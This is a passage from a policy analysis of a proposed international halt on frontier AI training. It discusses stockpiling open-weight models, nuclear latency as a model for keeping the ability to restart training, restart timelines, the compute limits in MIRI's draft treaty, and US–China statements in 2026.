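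Further training can supply such background knowledge with little compute. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens of new documents would take about one sixteen-thousandth of a treaty cap of 10^25 operations. Repeated rounds could gradually damage the model's other abilities, but engineers could avoid this by returning to the original weights each year and training on all the accumulated new material together. After ten years, a run on ten billion tokens would still use less than a thousandth of the cap.

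Resistance to attack is harder to maintain, because enemies would have years to search the same public weights for weaknesses. The ministry would have to collect new attacks, train its model to resist them and filter suspicious documents before the model read them. The owner of a closed model would have to do the same work, but attackers could not examine its weights. If the treaty allowed this maintenance, closed models would probably hold up better over time.

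The chips that run a model also eventually fail, and their replacements may need new software. Anyone can write that software for a public model. A popular model will attract volunteers and chipmakers to do it, but a ministry that chose an obscure one might have to do the work alone. Compressing the weights or changing the software that runs them can also alter a model's answers, so the model would need retesting after each move to new machines.

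The stock would consist of the models developers had published before the agreement took effect. ChinaTalk expects the October draft to encourage Chinese companies to release large models quickly, before the rules become final, because the rules exempt anything already public. Treaty talks with a known deadline might cause a similar rush, unless governments told their companies to hold back. Storage is cheap enough that a ministry has little reason to wait for the talks before downloading models.

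## Keeping the ability to restart frontier training

A ministry that has stored the best open-weight models can use them for years, but it cannot produce a better one if a rival breaks the agreement. A cautious government would therefore want to keep the capacity to restart frontier training. Political scientists have long studied the nuclear equivalent, known as nuclear latency.

### Nuclear latency and hedging

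Countries have nuclear latency if they have the technology to make nuclear weapons but have not yet made any, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explained in a talk at UCLA. Latency can be a by-product of a civilian power programme, but nuclear hedging is a deliberate strategy. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* uses the term for keeping open, or seeming to keep open, a fairly quick route to the bomb that would rely on the country's own technology and might take from several weeks to a few years.

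Levite wanted to explain why forecasters in the 1960s had wrongly expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, a question he returned to in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019). Many of the countries that worried the forecasters had given up their programmes, held back or hedged. He gives most of the credit to the United States, for creating a political climate that encouraged them to stop. That makes the idea of hedging harder to apply to AI. Hedging states stayed unarmed partly because a stronger country pressed or protected them, and no country can do that for both the United States and China.

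Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, measured how common latency is by looking for plants that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries acquired this capacity, but only ten built weapons.

Japan is the standard case. It can enrich uranium and holds tonnes of separated plutonium, but has no nuclear weapons. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of another of Fuhrmann's talks, Japan has used this position by signalling that it might build them, for example by indicating that if a North Korean missile landed on its soil, it could start production soon after.

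### Whether latency deters or provokes

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2004 that a smart country would "just develop that capability. And that is the best deterrence", as War on the Rocks reports. Fuhrmann is more cautious. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book on the subject, sets out three ways in which latency might discourage an attack:

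- The attack might push the victim to build nuclear weapons (proliferation).
- The victim might build them and then retaliate (delayed attack).
- The attacker might suspect that the victim already has some (doubt).

Fuhrmann concludes that nuclear latency can make a country safer, but less reliably than its advocates think. NSI reports that his research found that states with latent capacity and restrained programmes tended to benefit diplomatically. Countries that seem to be pursuing a bomb have done worse. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, although neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon.

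It is hard to tell how much latency itself contributes to deterrence. American nuclear weapons also protect Japan, and they may be what deters its neighbours. Fuhrmann's 20 case studies are too few to separate the two effects with much confidence.

Countries also use nuclear latency as leverage. According to War on the Rocks, some American allies hint that they might build nuclear weapons, hoping Washington will strengthen its commitment to defend them. A European government could similarly use its training capacity to win firmer guarantees of access to American models.

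Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, found that threats to build a bomb work best in a "sweet spot". A country with too little nuclear capacity can't make the threat believable, and one with too much can't convince others that it will keep a promise not to build. According to New Books Network's page on his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, the sweet spot is roughly the ability to make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the heart of a bomb. A state that signed an agreement to stop frontier AI training would have the same difficulty, because the closer it stayed to restarting, the less its rival would trust its promise.

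### What a state would have to keep

Some parts of a state's ability to restart frontier training would survive a long pause better than others, and a ministry that ran and adapted open-weight models would preserve some of these parts through that work.

| Part | What happens in a pause | What work on open models preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chips gradually fail and become outdated, but power connections last | Working chips, though perhaps at many small sites |
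| Engineers | They take other jobs | People who fine-tune and run large models |
| Data | Stored text lasts but goes out of date | A supply of new documents, questions and corrected answers |
| Training code | It needs changes to run on new chips | The parts that fine-tuning also uses |
| Recent practice | It fades fastest | Practice on small and medium-sized runs |

Chips and power are the most expensive items. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. It needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If a government gave up frontier training, the owner of such a site could still rent it out to run existing models.

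A military's own chips might be less useful. If it put 64 chips at each of 100 bases, it would have 6,400 in all but could not easily combine them for a large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange data over very fast links.

Practical experience is harder to preserve. In a run on 100,000 chips, parts fail all the time, and engineers must find the fault and resume from saved weights without losing days of work. They must also choose settings that are too expensive to test at full scale. Engineers on the Army's TRACLM run, which used four chips for 26 hours, would have learned almost nothing about these problems.

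Such knowledge is easily lost. When American weapons engineers tried to make more Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads, production had stopped years earlier and most of the people who understood how to make it had left. Their successors needed years to recover the process.

Larger adaptation projects preserve more of the skills needed for frontier training. Engineers who use feedback to train a model with trillions of weights need many chips and face some of the same problems as a frontier team. If Grogan is right that developers now get much of a model's ability after its initial training, these engineers would be practising an important part of frontier work. They could also restart frontier training from published weights instead of random numbers, at least for a first improvement. A state that trained domestic models below the treaty's limit would keep even more of these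 skills.

### How long a restart would take

Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run uses 40% of that, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 a second:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

With 20,000 chips, the same run takes about two years.

The team also needs time to prepare. Suppose engineers who have stayed together need one month before the main run, while a government that has let its engineers disperse needs nine months to hire people, repair the code and carry out trial runs. After the main run, either team spends two months on further training and tests. These periods are assumptions, but under them, letting the team disperse delays a restart by eight months.

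| Chips | Team | Preparation | Main run | Later training and tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Together | 1 month | 5 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 100,000 | Dispersed | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| 20,000 | Together | 1 month | 24 months | 2 months | 27 months |
| 20,000 | Dispersed | 9 months | 24 months | 2 months | 35 months |

A state with few chips would do better to aim for a smaller run with better methods. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, and by Epoch's estimate of the operations it required, 20,000 chips could have done its main training run in just over eight days. But the team would have to know Moonshot's methods, and developing them itself would take many experiments.

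In Gan's example, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 18.9 if a country can restart as soon as it detects cheating, until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. The country has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, and at least 6.89 of them must remain after any delay for cooperation to be worthwhile. A delay of just over five months therefore rules out cooperation from the beginning, so a team that needs nine months to reassemble would be too slow to serve as a hedge.

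The model may even overstate how quickly ability recovers, because it assumes that ability improves as soon as research resumes. A new base model may not be usable for months, though engineers could partly make up for the delay by improving existing models.

### Why a hedge makes signing safer

A government that signs an agreement to halt frontier training might be wrong about its rival. If it has kept its chips and engineers, the mistake would set it back some months, but if it has let them go, it may not recover. Keeping the ability to restart would also make it less risky to stop first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a plan in which the United States halts on its own, then uses its lead to negotiate an international halt. Few American officials would support that unless the country could resume training if the talks failed.

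Agreements also end for reasons other than secret cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives two examples. One is New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which was disrupted by tensions over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The other is the Iran nuclear deal, which the post says barely lasted two years.

A hedge can also deter cheating, because a cheater benefits only until the other side catches up. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat at the start of the pause, since a country that is caught ends up in the race it could have had anyway. But if the follower cheated regardless, it would still succeed 68% of the time. Defence planners tend to prepare for what a rival could do, so they would probably want a much higher chance of detection.

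The leader may have more time than these figures imply. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final level, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, first because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can exploit it while it lasts, for example by breaking into the leader's military networks.

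Deterrence also depends on whether the government would restart. In Gan's main example it would, because restarting recovers 1.2 units of strategic value, more than the 0.8 units lost to spending and added risk. He then tries the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. In that case, the leader would rather stay paused even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

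The more dangerous a government thinks frontier training is, the less its rivals will believe a threat to resume it. This is a problem for people who want an agreement for safety's sake, because the threat would be more credible from officials who mainly fear falling behind.

### When both sides can restart quickly

A hedge protects the state that has it, but it also gives a rival something to fear. Suppose two states with equal chips have stopped, and one secretly restarts. The honest state starts its own run when inspectors notice. It will get its new model later than the cheater by:

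detection time + own restart time − cheater's restart time

The cheater's restart time minus the detection time gives the warning the honest state has before the cheater's model is ready. If detection takes five months, the restart times above for 100,000 chips give these results:

| | Honest state's restart | Cheater's restart | Warning | Delay behind the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their teams | 8 months | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months |
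| Only the cheater keeps its team | 16 months | 8 months | 3 months | 13 months |
| Both let their teams disperse | 16 months | 16 months | 11 months | 5 months |

No government should give up its ability to restart frontier training while its rival keeps one. But the situation is more stable if both would need longer to restart. If one then cheats, the honest state ends up no further behind and has eight more months of warning in which to use diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. Inspectors also have more chances to notice a secret project that takes longer.

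If each side could restart training and produce a model in only four months, a side that cheated would have its model a month before inspectors noticed. In a crisis, each government might suspect that the other had already restarted and begin its own training without waiting for proof.

Cheating is most dangerous between equally capable rivals, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's example, if a lead becomes decisive only after 12 months of full-speed progress, two equal countries can cooperate until month 12.4. If six months is enough, they can never cooperate at his baseline cost of inspection.

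Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the fullest case against keeping capacity in reserve. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would hold back software while the stock of chips grows. Forethought estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore be about 25 times faster and take about two weeks. In 2040, it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

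A cheater could also immediately use every published method that the agreement had banned. Forethought fears that a secret project could gain a decisive lead within a week, which would tempt each side to act first.

These figures are for a pause that begins when models are much more capable than today's, while chips keep accumulating. A halt in 2026 that also froze the number of chips would store up far less. Similarly, in Gan's results, cooperation would end sooner if computing power grew faster. It would last until month 18.9 if computing power doubled every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubled every three.

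The AI Futures Project addresses this problem with a principle that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down, chips added since it began would be destroyed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the arrangement, as Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless its rival kept sending them encrypted messages.

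Forethought doubts that a government would go through with the destruction, because it would lose its own data centres too. Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage" outside the scheme, in proportion to what it had before the deal. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because if only those chips were left, its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

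Forethought would rather stop adding chips and let AI capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would leave less unused capacity to draw on if the deal failed, though secret projects could copy software more easily than chips. Forethought also argues that governments could switch to adding chips later, but that persuading them to destroy chips they already had would be very hard.

An agreement with a fixed end date would create a related problem. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to expand. Restart times would then get shorter just as each side was wondering what the other would do.

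### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Nuclear inspectors can measure stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Frontier training has no comparable material. The nearest thing is computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls one of the most promising areas for verification because developers cannot do without it.

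Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. If a fifth of those 660,000 were in one hidden cluster, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 110 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so a state would first have to gather them, and the cluster's power use might reveal it.

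The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. It also calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But 1.5% of ten million chips is 150,000, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Whether such a run would matter depends on how far ahead the best legal models already were.

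Civilian use is also harder to separate from military use. An enrichment plant that supplies ordinary power stations makes uranium far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. A data centre that runs models for customers could start training one the next day with no visible change to the building. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were computing, which companies and armed forces would resist. A large stock of chips is also weak evidence that a country intends to restart frontier training, because a country with a big AI industry would have one anyway.

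The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink nearly as fast. A halt would probably slow the progress in training methods, because researchers could no longer test ideas on frontier runs. The table shows how many H100-class chips could match the original 145-day run if methods kept improving at their past rate or at half that pace (a factor of 1.73 a year).

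| Length of pause | Chips needed at the past rate | Chips needed at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 33,000 | 58,000 |
| 2 years | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 3 years | 3,700 | 19,000 |

If frontier training needed fewer chips, an honest state would spend less to keep the ability to restart it. But a state that cheated could also hide its cluster more easily, because an inspection system designed to find 100,000 chips could miss a few thousand.

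In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which presents Plan A, readers disagreed about the risk that somebody would find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. One wanted to restrict the publication of AI research to prevent this. Another objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, either could use it in secret. A third thought the risk was smaller, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, the half-pace column may still be too pessimistic for a halt that froze the number of chips.

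The comparison also fails because a late model may be less useful than a late bomb. A country that builds its first bomb two years after its rival can still threaten that rival's cities, so the prospect of a delayed attack can deter. A model finished two years late may be unable to compete with the rival's latest one in an attack on a defended network. Even with excellent engineers, a state without nuclear weapons would need an ally to protect it while it caught up.

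## What would make restraint acceptable to defence ministries

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit future research to defensive measures such as vaccines and field detectors, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This is one of the better precedents for a military accepting that its remaining capabilities are enough.

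### The 1969 renunciation

To give up biological weapons, Nixon first had to separate them from chemical ones. In the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he ordered officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two as separate programmes. This let the United States keep chemical weapons for retaliation.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Their military value was also doubtful, because a disease takes days to disable soldiers and may spread to the army that released it. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger studies showing that the weapons were high-risk and had limited utility. If an enemy used biological weapons, the United States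 could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Politics also influenced Nixon's decision. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the biological programme, and Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted a decision because the unsettled policy was making his delegation's work harder, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so it is hard to know how much the military argument mattered.

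The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

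The Soviet Union signed the agreement and broke it for twenty years, but the United States apparently lost little, because American nuclear weapons already helped to deter anything Soviet biological weapons threatened. A state that wants language models mainly for desk work could likewise give up frontier training without much inspection. The Pentagon could not, because it thinks frontier models are very useful. Nixon's argument about control is the part of his reasoning most likely to persuade it. If officials came to believe that they could not control the next generation of models, they would have a reason to give those models up whatever their military value.

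### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, most of which are more useful than biological ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the need for monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If no level of inspection can confirm compliance without making the state too vulnerable, the states keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the superpower rivalry of the Cold War, the arms races between the world wars, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War.

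Civilian uses make agreement harder but don't rule it out, since many agreements have limited things with civilian counterparts, such as rockets and warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology matter: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors who cannot tell the uses apart have to look more closely, which exposes many secrets if the technology is widespread. Agreement is hardest when a technology has both problems.

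AI is hard to restrict because the same model on the same chips can plan a bombing raid or a delivery route, and because both armies and companies increasingly depend on such models. But a ban on frontier training would apply to everyone, so inspectors would need to determine only whether a set of chips was training a large model or running an old one. That is easier than determining whether a model is military, though inspectors would still need some access to military data centres.

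### What a draft agreement would let armed forces do

Drafts of such agreements already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium and borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These are very different models for a defence ministry, because the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it denies to everyone else, while the chemical convention requires all its members to give up chemical weapons.

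The most detailed draft agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its team admits that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that the United States would give up its lead by signing.

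The MIRI draft lets people go on running existing models. It also has no general exemption for armed forces, which are used to getting one. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes. Three limits on training would matter most to a ministry:

- No new model may take more than 10^24 operations to train.
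- No further training of a model that predates the agreement may take more than 10^23.
- Any run above 10^22 needs approval in advance, and smaller runs need none.

The table applies these limits to military projects and to some larger runs. The operations for TRACLM and EdgeRunner are upper estimates.

| Training | Operations | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's TRACLM | 1.2 × 10^20 | No approval needed |
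| One run for EdgeRunner 20B | 1.4 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 10 billion tokens of new documents | 6.2 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Forty EdgeRunner runs, if inspectors count them as one | 5.7 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Prohibited |
| A new model trained like Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

The case in the fourth row is a real possibility because the draft's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a ministry could get around the limit by training the same model in many small steps.

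The limit that matters for classified work is 10^22 FLOP. Above it, a ministry would have to give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to all its training data and code. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person, and the staff could ask for a copy of the finished model. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to show its intelligence reports to a body that shares information about training runs with Beijing. Below 10^22 FLOP, a ministry could still train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 16 billion tokens, almost 200 times the amount of Army text that TRAC collected, but it could not do the far heavier further training that now gives commercial models much of their ability.

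The rules on chips might annoy a military more. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so a ministry could run it only at a declared site, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would fit on undeclared chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each declared site within 12 hours of an international airport, which would be difficult if the chips were on a warship. Except in emergencies, a ministry would need approval to move its chips and would have to request it two weeks ahead.

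Under the MIRI draft, sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, to preserve some secrecy. The draft acknowledges that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, and that other states may think special treatment unfair.

A military could also exceed the draft's limit on further training, 10^23 operations, with chips it never had to declare, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 operations, so they would reach the limit in 73 days, provided the model was small enough to fit on them.

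### What three kinds of state would keep and lose

| State | Would keep | Would lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Their best existing models, including closed ones, and a veto over decisions under the agreement | New frontier and near-frontier models, heavy further training of old ones, and some secrecy about data centres |
| States with their own developers, such as France and South Korea | Existing domestic models, and new ones small enough for the cap | The next generation of strong domestic models, and the freedom to train any but the smallest without American and Chinese approval |
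| States that only adapt | Downloaded weights, small fine-tuning runs and legal access to new chips | Better free models from other countries, and the right to run large groups of chips unobserved |

The table understates the difference between the United States and China, because a halt would preserve the American lead. China's leaders would have more reason to accept one if they expected the lead to grow without it, but they may not.

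France and South Korea would probably have the most reason to object. Even now their models are near-frontier only by a generous definition. At 20 tokens per weight, a cap of 10^24 operations allows a new model of about 91 billion weights, compared with 290 billion under a cap of 10^25. That might be enough for office work, but it would rule out the kind of model that South Korea's programme is meant to produce. Any domestic model of more than about nine billion weights would also require Chinese consent, even for a country that trained its own model to avoid depending on foreigners.

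A state that only adapts open-weight models loses less from restraint, and the MIRI draft puts more pressure on it to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. A country that stayed out could keep the weights it had downloaded but would struggle to replace the chips that run them.

### What governments have said in 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but American defence officials did not. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race the United States must not lose (Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing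 Politico). Shortly before Amodei's essay, Under Secretary Emil Michael had dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning as a product of fear of change. He said that markets, industry cooperation and contact with government could deal with the dangers, according to 杨's *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*.

Stanley's argument works against a pause by the United States alone. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a pause on the day Stanley spoke, but he has also asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international one. An agreement that China kept would not be unilateral disarmament. Stanley did not say whether he would accept such an agreement, but he did say he wanted to maintain American dominance, which suggests he might not.

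China has not welcomed the companies' proposal either, and called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A government that is behind has some reason to be suspicious when the leading companies suggest that everyone slow down.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that they should prevent misunderstandings and help the two sides share methods for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury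 Secretary*). None of this limits training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

The main result since October is an understanding about how military AI is used. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because a targeting program looks the same to an inspector whether or not an officer has to approve each strike. Seven weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans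 for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He argued that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

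In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These voluntary rules govern how companies manage their models and do not limit how large a model they may train. A government could support everything it has agreed to this year and still refuse a restraint agreement.

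### Which objections better terms could answer

A restraint agreement like the one MIRI proposes would let defence staff keep using their current models, so ministries have little reason to fear losing them. That includes everyone who uses GenAI.mil. Stanley says that up to 2 million people now use it each week, while perhaps 80,000 in the whole department used AI before it.

The fear that inspectors would spy is more serious, but negotiators could reduce it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but could not go inside the plants. Inspectors of a military data centre could similarly measure its power use and network traffic from outside. They could also check the wiring before the ministry loaded anything secret, because a site with slow links between its servers could run existing models but could not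 easily train a new one.

Negotiators could go further and exempt further training of existing models if it uses fewer than 10^23 operations, so that no foreigner would need to see classified data. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and small training runs are hard to detect too. The exemption would give armed forces more room to improve their models, but inspectors would lose little, since a military with 16 undeclared chips could probably do this much training anyway.

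The agreement could reassure a ministry that fears cheating by monitoring chips and letting signatories keep the engineers and equipment they would need to restart training. But keeping that capacity would make the monitoring less reassuring, because a signatory that can restart quickly gives its rival less warning. France and South Korea would need a higher cap, inspectors from states other than the two leaders, or a share in a jointly inspected model, though a higher cap would also let everyone train closer to the frontier.

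If one American company owns the best model for finding flaws in software, other signatories will want a promise of access to it for their network defenders. The agreement could include such a promise, and NATO's arrangement with OpenAI shows how it might work. But Washington could break the promise, as European customers learned in June when they lost access to Anthropic's models. Only a copy of the weights would remove that risk, and the United States would be very reluctant to provide one.

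Some objections would remain under any of these terms. A government that wants a larger lead will not get one from an agreement to stop, however good the inspection. An official such as Michael, who thinks markets can deal with the dangers, will see mostly drawbacks in restraint. Inspectors also cannot rule out that a few researchers have found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model.

A treaty also cannot guarantee that its members will act when someone breaks it. Critics of arms control complain that governments tend to overlook violations to save an agreement. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but remained in the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet programme continued for at least another decade. The United States could wait because it did not want the weapons for itself. Officials who expect competition in AI to be winner-take-all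 would find it much harder to wait.
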